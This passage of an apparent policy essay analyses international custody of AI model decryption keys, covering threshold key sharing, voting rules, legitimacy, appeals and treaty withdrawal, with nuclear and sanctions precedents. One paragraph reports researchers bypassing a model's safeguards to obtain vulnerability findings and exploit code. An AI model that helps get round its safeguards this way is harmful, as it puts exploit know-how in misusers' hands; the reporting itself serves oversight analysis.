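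Other governments at the Security Council wanted international rules close to what he was rejecting. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm from concentrating so much power in a few countries and companies, and Panama's foreign minister wanted international rules that would ensure equal access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that agreements must be verifiable because countries may not trust one another.

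Kratsios objected to control by international bodies. A small group of states, including the United States, could split a key among themselves without such a body. But this arrangement would still give foreign governments a say over an American model, so his objection would probably apply to it too.

By the summer of 2026, the US government was taking the dangers more seriously, but it responded by tightening its own control. In June, according to Sobhan, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most advanced models before any trusted partner gets access. On September 29, according to the Associated Press, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

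Reuters reported that after Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These talks could eventually produce an agreement, but as announced, neither the dialogue nor the accord gives a foreign government any say over an American model.

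China has shown that it distrusts American hardware. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The agency claimed that the chip contained a backdoor and demanded documents about it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The suspicion had some basis, because some members of the US Congress had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location.

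MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that NVIDIA's security chief, David Reber, had denied more than once that the company's GPUs had backdoors. His blog post for NVIDIA, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that an off-switch would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning, because the chip's built-in government access had created a central weakness and put users off. It also compared a chip with an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

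The comparison is a good argument against a secret switch, or one that a government imposes on foreign buyers. A custody agreement would be public, and the state that owned the chips would have consented to it. But the lock would then have to stay outside that state's control, which NVIDIA also opposes. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument because it wants to sell chips in both countries.

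The documents China demanded can describe the features that a designer put into a chip, but they cannot prove that it has no others. Any custodian would face the same problem. If China suspects a chip made for ordinary commercial use, it will look far more closely at hardware that can lock its best model.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

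On June 12, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for the company. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not give details of the government's security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

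The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

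On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. According to Sobhan, he added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

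The government did all this without a key, a special chip or a treaty. It gave an order to an American company, and foreign customers lost access because they used the model on machines the company controlled. The United States already holds alone the power it would have to share under international custody.

The episode also suggests how a leading state would react to having a custodian. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this decision was not transparent or grounded in technical facts. The US government would probably make a similar objection if a custodian cut off access to its own model based on evidence it had not seen.

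A custodian would also struggle to set finer limits on who could use a model. Attestation identifies a machine and its software, but not the user's nationality. To admit only some users, the custodian would have to approve a program that checked identities, and then trust those checks.

### Why dependent states would want a share of the key

Politicians outside the United States reacted with alarm. The Armenian news site Mitk quoted Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been trying it out. A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

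Abecassis and colleagues had described the underlying problem seven months earlier. A country without a leading model can use a foreign one and risk its owner restricting the service, or it can avoid foreign models and fall behind. They recommend that mid-sized countries build their own models together.

Some people think the danger of a cut-off is smaller. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls the order a knee-jerk response to one security report and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies have also kept buying American technology, mostly because it performs better. Still, a government that runs hospitals or an army may want protection even against an unlikely cut-off.

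Custody could provide that protection only under fairly demanding conditions. Suppose nine states, several of them European, hold shares of the key to A's model, and any six of them can together use the key. If the encrypted weights are only in A's data centers, the European states can help lock the model but can't run it. They could threaten to lock it if A cut them off, but carrying out the threat would leave everyone without the model.

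To keep the service running against A's wishes, the Europeans would need their own copy of the encrypted weights, enough chips, and six key shares that A did not control. A would then lose the power to withdraw its model from foreigners, a power the United States used in June and has reserved the right to use again. The Europeans would still have protected access only to the deposited version, because A could withhold its next model from them.

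Dependent states have other ways to secure access that require less of the leading state. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers, backed by credible trade threats. A contract is easier to negotiate than a treaty on keys, though an export control can override it.

Another option is to download an open Chinese model, which no foreign government can switch off once it runs on local machines. Reiners thinks the low price and independence of these models may prove irresistible. This option weakens the demand for custody, but it may not last. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to discourage open releases as models become more dangerous.

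### Money, machines and matching deposits

Forethought lists several incentives for the United States to join an international project, beginning with shared costs. How much cost sharing would matter depends on how expensive training becomes. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for 2028, and extending their growth rate gives about $37 billion in 2030.

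Under Forethought's plan, the other investors would pay 48% of the cost. That would save the United States $480 billion on the higher cost estimate but only about $18 billion on the lower one. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, so saving $18 billion would be a weak incentive. Cost sharing also suits joint development better than international custody of decryption keys, because partners who had paid for a model and were entitled to part of its profits would press for permission to run it.

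Other countries can apply stronger pressure through supply chains. Dada points out in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, while South Korea makes high-speed memory and Japan makes much of the other manufacturing equipment. She thinks each country's advantage is fragile on its own, but that together they could bargain for access to the best models.

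The first test of this idea was discouraging. In June 2026 the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. The main request from Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, who signed in Washington, was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that he did not get one, although France had earlier obtained informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports.

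The suppliers did not threaten to withhold anything on that occasion, so this was a mild test. A real threat might work better, but the suppliers would lose their largest customers and encourage the United States to develop replacements. American officials made a similar calculation in 2025, when they relaxed controls on chip sales to China partly to keep Huawei from taking the market. Such pressure might get a leading state to sign an agreement, but it would do less to keep that state in the agreement once it had its own machines. A state that signed under pressure would also have more reason to hide a copy of its model.

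Reciprocal deposits fit the purpose of custody better. If states A and B each hold shares of the other's key, both are restrained, and B risks losing access to its own model if it blocks A's without good reason. The threat of retaliation works best when both states depend on their models to a similar extent. If A's hospitals use its model every day and B hardly uses its own, B has little to lose by blocking A's.

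The parties would also have to decide what counts as a matching deposit. If every state deposits its best model, a state with weaker AI may hand over something harmless in exchange for a lock on a leading state's most valuable technology. If the rule covers only models above a certain level of capability, the weaker state may have nothing to deposit. The United States and China could probably find a fair match more easily than either could with a smaller country, and an agreement between those two would cover most of the world's computing power.

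### Military exemptions and guaranteed shares

The simplest way to win over a leading state's generals would be to exempt military models. Arms control offers a limited precedent in the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine but not to make a bomb. A military exemption for AI would go further, because it would permit the use that rivals fear most.

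An exemption for military models would be hard to limit, because military and civilian versions may have the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, used the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a state could keep a usable military copy outside custody, its engineers could use that copy for anything, and locking the civilian version would restrict only the state's ordinary users.

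How much a military exemption would damage the agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. If the parties mainly want to keep a dangerous model away from criminals and careless companies, custody of the civilian version would still have much of its value. If they want to stop one state from overpowering the others, custody would have almost no value. A narrower exemption might cover only small models trained for a single task, such as guiding a drone. But inspectors would then have to examine military models to confirm that they were small, which would bring back the problem of secrecy.

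A guaranteed share of the key looks less damaging, but it can protect A against two different dangers. A might fear that the others will open its model without permission, or that they will refuse to open it when A needs it. With nine shares and a threshold of six, the number that A holds has the following effects:

| Shares A holds | Can the others decrypt without A? | Shares A needs from the others | Shares that must refuse to stop A |
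|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 4 | No | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 5 | No | 1 of 4 | All 4 |
| 6 | No | None | Nobody can stop A |

With four shares, A can guarantee that nobody opens its model without its consent. This addresses the fear of theft by the other holders, and it does little harm to the agreement if the main purpose is to keep the model locked. But a rule that opened A's model to the others after a breach would fail, because A could refuse.

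A blocking share does not let A open its own model in a war, so A would probably ask for five shares, which would mean it needed only one other holder to agree. B would object that A could always find one. Forethought's plan gives the United States a similar advantage in voting, since its 52% of the votes lets it block any decision that needs two-thirds. The plan's key rule gives the United States no such advantage, because each founder counts equally.

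B has the opposite interest. If B holds four shares of A's key, it can lock A's model by itself, even during a war between them, which A would be very unlikely to accept. A compromise might give A four shares, B three and two neutral states one each. If B refused to release its shares, A would need both neutrals to open its model, so B could block A with the support of just one of them.

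## Legitimacy and accountability of a key authority

If state A holds four shares of the key to its model, state B holds three, and two neutral states hold one each, that allocation determines who can decrypt the model, but not who is allowed to or why anyone else should accept their decision.

The treaty gives its key holders legal authority, which is permission to lock or release a model under stated rules. Cryptographic power is the ability to do so, and it comes from having enough shares, with or without permission. Legitimacy is the right to make the decision, which gives even people who dislike a decision a reason to respect it. Holders can have one of these without the others. For example, six officials who sell their shares can decrypt the model without any legal authority. Two dictators could sign a treaty that gives a custodian full legal authority but little legitimacy.

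A key authority needs legitimacy, even though encryption also works against people who reject it, because it depends on governments to deposit their models, admit inspectors, fund it and let engineers repair its modules. A government that thinks the authority has no right to decide will also feel more justified in hiding a copy.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a test of whether an international institution has the right to rule, as distinct from whether people believe it does. The test is less demanding than justice, because governments disagree about justice and would never jointly support an institution if each insisted on its own ideal.

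Buchanan and Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" rejects three simpler tests of an institution's legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak state that would suffer badly by staying out hardly joins freely, and officials make many decisions with little control from voters. Global democracy would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

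Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. The institution should also avoid persistent violations of basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own procedures and goals. Its claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these three criteria. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it and let them challenge its aims.

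Consent is the hardest criterion to apply to a body that controls AI models. Custody would achieve little without China, but under this criterion the consent of an undemocratic government that violates its citizens' rights adds no legitimacy. An authority run jointly by China and the United States would therefore have to rely heavily on its results for legitimacy. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that institutions can have some legitimacy because they are useful, even if they are undemocratic and no free and fair agreement created them.

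The human rights criterion matters most when the authority refuses a request, such as one to unlock a model that could help design a vaccine. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must provide something merely because it can. Their warning is a reasonable defense of the refusal if the applicant wants to borrow another party's model. It is a much weaker defense if the applicant wants its own model unlocked, because the authority has then prevented the applicant from helping itself.

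Custody must do better than data center inspections by an agency that holds no keys to pass the test of comparative benefit. If hidden copies are common, custody restrains only honest states, and inspection alone may be the better choice. The authority must also treat similar requests alike. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A key authority that answered an American ally within hours but took weeks to answer the same request from a poor state would have the same fault, even if every decision was legal.

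In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information about whether officials have met them, and the ability to penalize officials who have not. It also matters who can impose the penalties. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its largest donors. A key custodian could similarly be accountable to nine governments but not to the other people whom a misused model might harm.

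The standard may be too lenient for a key authority. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that generally cannot coerce anyone, such as the World Trade Organization, whose rulings a government can defy. A key authority could stop a hospital's software without the government's cooperation, which is a good reason to demand stronger rights of appeal.

### Fifty-two percent of the votes and one-ninth of the key

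Forethought's proposed project would divide legal authority differently from control of the key. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the eight other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve another 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% to new members. Any six founders could unlock the key, even without the United States.

The other countries cannot reach two-thirds with their 48%. But six of the eight other founders could together decrypt the model if they had the encrypted file, and half of the project's data centers would be outside the United States. The table assumes that the eight divide their 15% equally, that the reserved votes count, and that countries buy all the equity on sale.

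| Who agrees | Votes | Key parts | Do they have two-thirds of the votes? | Can they decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six founders, without the United States | 11% | 6 | No | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No | Yes |
| The United States and five other founders | 61% | 6 | No | Yes |
| The United States and all eight other founders | 67% | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The United States and new members with 20% | 72% | 1 | Yes | No |

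The decision in the last row would be lawful only under the draft treaty. The main proposal also requires yes votes from six founders, which ensures that those who agree have enough key parts to carry out the decision. But a founder could still vote yes and then refuse to use its part, and neither version stops six founders from decrypting the model without a vote.

Companies may buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. Under the draft treaty it could then make major decisions alone, though it would still have only one part of the key.

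Managing the key is a less obvious problem. The draft's list of major decisions includes deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not choosing the software that guards the key. Anything not on the list needs only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The United States could therefore lawfully order new release rules for every founder's module, and the other founders could protect themselves only by refusing to install them.

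The parties could align votes and keys by distributing them in the same proportions. For example, they could create 100 key shares, give 52 to the United States and set the threshold at 67. A group could then decrypt the model only if it also had the votes. The United States could not open a stored model alone, so the scheme would still protect against an American seizure of the encrypted file. However, every country that bought votes would become a custodian and have to guard its key shares. The holders would also need to issue new shares whenever the votes changed. Forethought notes that the American share in Intelsat began at 60.1% in 1964 and that the permanent agreements of 1973 capped it at 40%.

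Alternatively, each founder could keep one share and have its module check the vote. Every government would sign its vote electronically, and the module would add up the signed votes before producing a partial decryption, so nobody would have to trust a secretariat to count them. But each module would be held by a government that might want to cheat, so this would make an unlawful decryption harder but not impossible.

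The parties could instead change the law to match the keys, so that any six founders could lawfully approve a release. That would be simple, but the United States would lose its veto, and Forethought gave it 52% of the votes largely so that it would accept the project. Some founders might prefer to keep the mismatch so that they could act if an American government blocked every vote, but six of them could also act secretly. For a model that should rarely run, matching the key shares to the votes seems the safest choice, because it does not rely on a module to restrain the government that holds it.

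### Unanimous approvers or a supermajority

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign a change to the rules that AI chips enforce. They compare this with a design in which a change needs only a supermajority of votes, and states may have different numbers of votes.

Unanimity protects against abuse because no group can impose rules that serve only its own politics. Adding more varied approvers strengthens this protection but slows decisions. Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block any new restriction, and so determine how much risk everyone runs.

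If unlocking a model requires unanimity, the most cautious member can block it, and so can the most hostile one. If the treaty also required unanimity to lock the model again, the most risk-tolerant member could block that. An agreement meant to prevent catastrophes should therefore make locking easier than unlocking. A six-of-nine rule with regular renewals does this, because any four key holders can end the approval by declining to renew it.

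Supermajority voting prevents one state from blocking everyone else, but it also allows other states to target one state. Aarne and Petrie give the example of rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology. They expect every major state to demand enough votes to block such rules, which would effectively make each one an approver. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could counter a dangerous concentration of power. States might accept that if they were sufficiently unsure which of them it would affect, but a state with three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is unlikely to be unsure.

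Smaller states could share one seat and approve or refuse changes as a bloc. This would give them a real veto, but they would first have to agree among themselves, and a member that lost the bloc's internal vote would have no protection. Forethought's plan gives no comparable voice to the people most likely to need such a seat. Forethought openly describes the plan's short list of founders as unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and considers the plan more legitimate than a purely American project but less legitimate than one led by the UN.

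Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the Council is less legitimate if this procedure leaves it unable to achieve one of its acknowledged main goals, stopping mass violations of human rights. The same criticism would apply to a key authority in which the states most able to misuse a powerful model could block any measure against themselves. A veto would also let a state refuse a rival's vaccine project for reasons unrelated to safety.

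Still, Buchanan and Keohane think weak states generally have less to fear from what powerful states do inside an institution than from what they do outside it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues more broadly for binding vetoes at specific points, such as before a state enriches uranium or a researcher begins an experiment on people, because voluntary guidelines consistently fail to restrain determined actors. But an ethics board does not usually compete with the researchers it stops, whereas the United States and China would be judging each other's models.

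Requiring proof of the grounds for a veto could help. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes simulations in which several parties shared an automated decision rule but kept some knowledge private. A two-of-three majority passed a change that harmed the third party. Under unanimity, with unreliable data, a mistaken party vetoed a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. Counting a veto only if an independent tester had re-measured the disputed cases resolved the conflicts. The simulations were small and did not involve governments, but a treaty could adopt the same rule. A state that claimed A's safety filter was easy to bypass would have to let a neutral laboratory check the claim.

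Aarne and Petrie compare the basic tasks that a chip could always run to a bill of rights, because no vote could take them away. For model custody, this might mean that A could always use an older, safer model. Losing a vote would then do less damage, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being excluded indefinitely from advanced AI research.

### Written grounds, audits and secrets

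*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the technical ability to stop an AI system from the institutional ability to decide to stop it. The paper is about AI companies, but its proposals suit a custodian well. Before anyone acts on an important decision, the organization would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. It would later add the outcome to the record.

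For A's vaccine project, the record would list the approved program and machines, the purpose, the expiry date, and the answer to each objection. A named person would be responsible for the decision. To protect officials from sanctions, the public record might name the minister who approved the release instead of the official who operated the module. An independent supervisor would know both names.

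Public reasons are harder to give when they contain secrets, because an explanation of why a safety filter fails may tell an attacker how to defeat it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a government to classify the contents of a record but never its existence, and would require a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. Buchanan and Keohane also start from a strong presumption of openness. They compare an institution that persistently hides its workings to a used-car seller who won't let the buyer's mechanic inspect the car.

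The custodian's public log could list each request's general purpose, its duration and the result of the vote. Security-cleared reviewers from several countries would see the evidence, and a smaller technical panel would see the tests of the model. Outsiders could then tell whether the custodian had skipped a step or treated two similar requests differently. The arrangement would not satisfy everyone, because the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

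Even a record of votes can reveal secrets. In a simulation in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, one party made nine proposals, watched how another voted, and estimated that party's private limit as 37, when the true value was 38. Publishing only vote totals did not always prevent such inferences in the simulations. B could submit a series of slightly different requests to learn which risks A's intelligence service took seriously, so the treaty would also need to limit repeated requests.

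Auditors should not depend on the custodian for their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest paying supervisors from a common fund and barring the organization they supervise from dismissing them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialized auditors in addition to ordinary government oversight, and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people managing the risks. A custodian's auditors could compare its log with the modules' own counters and submit false requests to check that they fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, so the auditors could also lock the model for an hour each year.

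### Appeal, removal and compensation

An appeal panel would have to rule on a release during the waiting period, before the custodian hands over the key. It could hear an appeal against a refusal afterward, but A might lose a great deal in the meantime, so the treaty might give the panel 48 hours to review an urgent refusal.

The panel would also need a way to carry out its ruling. Suppose five of nine governments approve A's request, four refuse, and the panel finds the refusals unjustified. The request would still be one partial decryption short of the required six. If the panel, instead of the secretariat, held the tenth key share and could use it only after publishing a ruling, it could supply the sixth.

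The panel's share would also help to remove bad custodians. The holders need six existing shares to issue a new set, so they can exclude up to three members. Four members who wrongly block the model can also block their own removal, even if the treaty allows their dismissal. With the panel's share, the other five could replace them.

Compensation can distort the decision. Suppose a 30-day refusal costs A $300 million, and the four governments that refused must split that cost equally if the panel rules against them. A government that expects to lose half of such cases would expect to pay $37.5 million for refusing and nothing for approving, so it might approve a dangerous request. Paying compensation from a fund that all the parties contribute to would avoid much of this pressure. A would still have to prove what it could have done with the model, which is especially difficult when the claimed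 loss is a vaccine it never designed.

International organizations usually have immunity from national courts. A 1946 convention protects the United Nations from lawsuits unless the UN waives its immunity, although the UN must provide another way to settle private claims. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune. The UN apologized in 2016 and announced a $400 million plan to help, but it raised only a small part of the money.

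International organizations are not always fully immune from lawsuits. In 2019, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 1945 law gives them only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. A custodian that charged for access to models might face such lawsuits in the United States unless its treaty gave it stronger protection.

Removing the authority's immunity altogether would let a judge in the host state seize a key module as evidence. The treaty should protect the modules, records and staff from national courts while allowing claims for money before an international tribunal. The tribunal's decisions would need guaranteed funding, or victims could win and still receive nothing. If governments held the key shares themselves, the treaty would also need their agreement to pay, because each would have its own immunity in foreign courts.

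### A harmful release and a costly refusal

Suppose the holders lawfully unlock A's model for 60 days of vaccine research. In the sixth week, a scientist on the approved team uses the model's answers to make a more dangerous virus. The virus escapes and kills people in C, a country outside the agreement. The custodian can refuse further use of the model but cannot take back the answers already given.

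Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge the decision by what the officials knew, not by how it turned out. If the officials disclosed the evidence and answered every warning in writing, they could use the record to defend themselves. If someone had warned about the scientist and received no answer, the responsible official should face a penalty. Either way, the people of C have suffered the same harm. The treaty therefore needs to provide compensation without requiring victims to prove misconduct, and let non-members bring claims. It should also give C a way to challenge the release rules before the next request.

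Suppose four governments lawfully refuse the same request, and the outbreak spreads. If they say the safety filter is weak, a laboratory can test it, and if the filter holds, the panel can use its key share to overrule them. But if they say the risk of helping someone design a virus outweighs the benefit of a vaccine, no test can settle that. The refusal would probably have to stand, and the fund might pay part of A's losses even though nobody broke a rule.

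The American order against Fable 5 shows how such a refusal could harm ordinary users. The law firm Steptoe's commentary, *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, points out that the order gave businesses a preview of losing a model indefinitely and without warning. A custodian could reduce the harm by giving notice, keeping an older model available and letting someone else review the decision.

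Officials will probably still prefer to refuse, because the public can identify the victims of a harmful release more easily than people whom a vaccine might have saved. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. To discourage custodians from doing the same, auditors should examine a random sample of refusals as closely as harmful releases.

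## What happens to the keys when a state withdraws

A government that loses an important appeal may leave the agreement instead of accepting the ruling. The custodian would still hold the key to a model whose owner no longer recognizes its authority.

A withdrawal could happen in four ways. In a lawful withdrawal, state A follows the treaty's exit procedure and the other parties continue without it. After a serious breach, the parties may suspend some of their duties while the treaty stays in force. The treaty may also collapse because so many states leave or stop cooperating that nobody is running the scheme. Or two rival groups may each claim to be A's government and send the custodian opposite instructions.

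### What the law of treaties provides

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets default rules for matters that a treaty leaves open. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A withdrawing state normally has to leave the whole treaty, so A could not withdraw from custody alone and keep its right to inspect B.

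Arms control treaties usually have an exit clause. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that each state makes this judgment for itself, and that the treaty has no procedure for testing whether the state made it in good faith.

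The notice gives the Security Council time to act. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, but added the notice to the Council and the statement of reasons. They conclude that the Council can delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. That would be little help if the United States or China withdrew, since either could veto the decision.

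Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers serious breaches, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A state especially affected by the breach can suspend its own duties toward the violator without the others' agreement. But a state relying on this article must normally notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of "special urgency". If B discovered that A was running a hidden copy, B's own model might stay locked meanwhile. A custody treaty could set a faster procedure, because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60.

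Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is the hardest provision to apply to a key. A state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but rights and legal situations created by its earlier performance survive. The withdrawing state would argue that leaving its key in custody was a continuing duty, which has ended. The other parties would reply that the deposit was a completed act and that the custodian's possession of the key survives. The withdrawing state's reading seems more natural, but a judge could accept either. Article 70 applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise, so one clear sentence in the custody treaty would prevent the dispute.

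The Convention's rule for suspension is more helpful, because Article 72 bars the parties from obstructing the treaty's resumption. Destroying A's key or giving it to B would obstruct it, so the custodian should keep the key. The Convention has no rule for choosing between rival governments.

### North Korea's thirty-day exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea announced that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the notice would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program, and IAEA inspectors watched the sealed facilities at Yongbyon.

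The arrangement broke down in late 2002. The United States had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and fuel oil deliveries under the agreement had stopped. On December 12, North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze. The IAEA (2002) announced that North Korea began cutting the seals on December 21 and within three days had cut most of them at three facilities. According to the IAEA, officials also covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, but the inspectors saved the recordings from all 15. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records that North Korea ordered the inspectors out on December 27 and that they left on December 31.

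North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, 2003, only 30 days after its letter about lifting the freeze. It said the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Kirgis thinks the short notice did not necessarily invalidate North Korea's withdrawal, because the treaty words the notice as a promise rather than a condition of leaving. States that could show harm might in theory claim reparation. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* notes that neither the treaty's members nor the Security Council had issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status. China opposed stronger measures, and in April 2003 the Council only expressed "concern". North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

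An IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a door but does not prevent them from opening it. Keeping the decryption key in foreign custody would offer more protection, because a state that expelled the inspectors would still have only an encrypted file, provided it had kept no other copy.

North Korea's safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its NPT membership, so a valid withdrawal would also end the inspectors' legal authority. A custody treaty could instead keep inspections going until the parties have settled what to do with the key. It should also require a state that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

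### Iran's recordings

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how a deposit can fail without any withdrawal. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law to end inspections that went beyond its basic safeguards. On February 21, 2021, two days before the law took effect, Iran and the IAEA reached a temporary compromise under which Iran would keep the recordings from the cameras at its declared nuclear sites for three months. Iran promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace, quotes Iran's atomic energy organization as saying that the recordings would otherwise "be deleted forever".

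Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement for a month in May and let it lapse on June 24. In September they agreed that the IAEA could access its monitoring equipment again. But the sanctions deal never came, the IAEA did not receive the full recordings, and in June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

The main weakness was that Iran kept the recordings itself and could threaten to destroy them. A neutral country could have stored an encrypted copy, with instructions to release the key when sanctions ended. Iran could then have withheld the contents but not erased them. A model custodian would have the same problem if A kept the only log of the model's use, because A could threaten to destroy it.

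Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again starting on February 28, 2026. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. By November, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant but had not returned to the bombed sites, and the agency could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said Iran would not allow access until the war had permanently ended and its conditions were met (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026).

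On November 12, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the NPT, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Iran had not given notice, so the treaty's three-month notice period had not begun. A custody treaty whose rules apply only after formal notice would not cover a case like this, so it also needs a rule for what happens to the keys after, say, two missed inspections, with some allowance for a state whose data centers are under attack.

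### Money in Brussels and gold in London

Custodians have sometimes refused to return what they held. Euroclear, a financial depository in Brussels, had about €190 billion of the Russian central bank's assets when the European Union froze them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia still owned the assets but could not use them. EU governments had to renew the freeze every six months until December 2025, when they made it indefinite so that a single member could no longer end it by refusing to renew it.

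They had much more trouble agreeing to give the money to somebody else. From 2024, the EU took most of the profits that Euroclear earned on the frozen assets and used them for Ukraine. But in December 2025, EU leaders failed to agree on using the assets themselves to finance a large loan. Belgium feared it might have to repay Russia. The EU decided to borrow €90 billion instead.

A host state could block the return of a model key in the same way. The Vienna Convention does not let a party use its own law to justify breaking a treaty, but the custodian's staff would probably obey the local law. Under a six-of-nine rule, A would lose access only if such legal orders blocked at least four holders.

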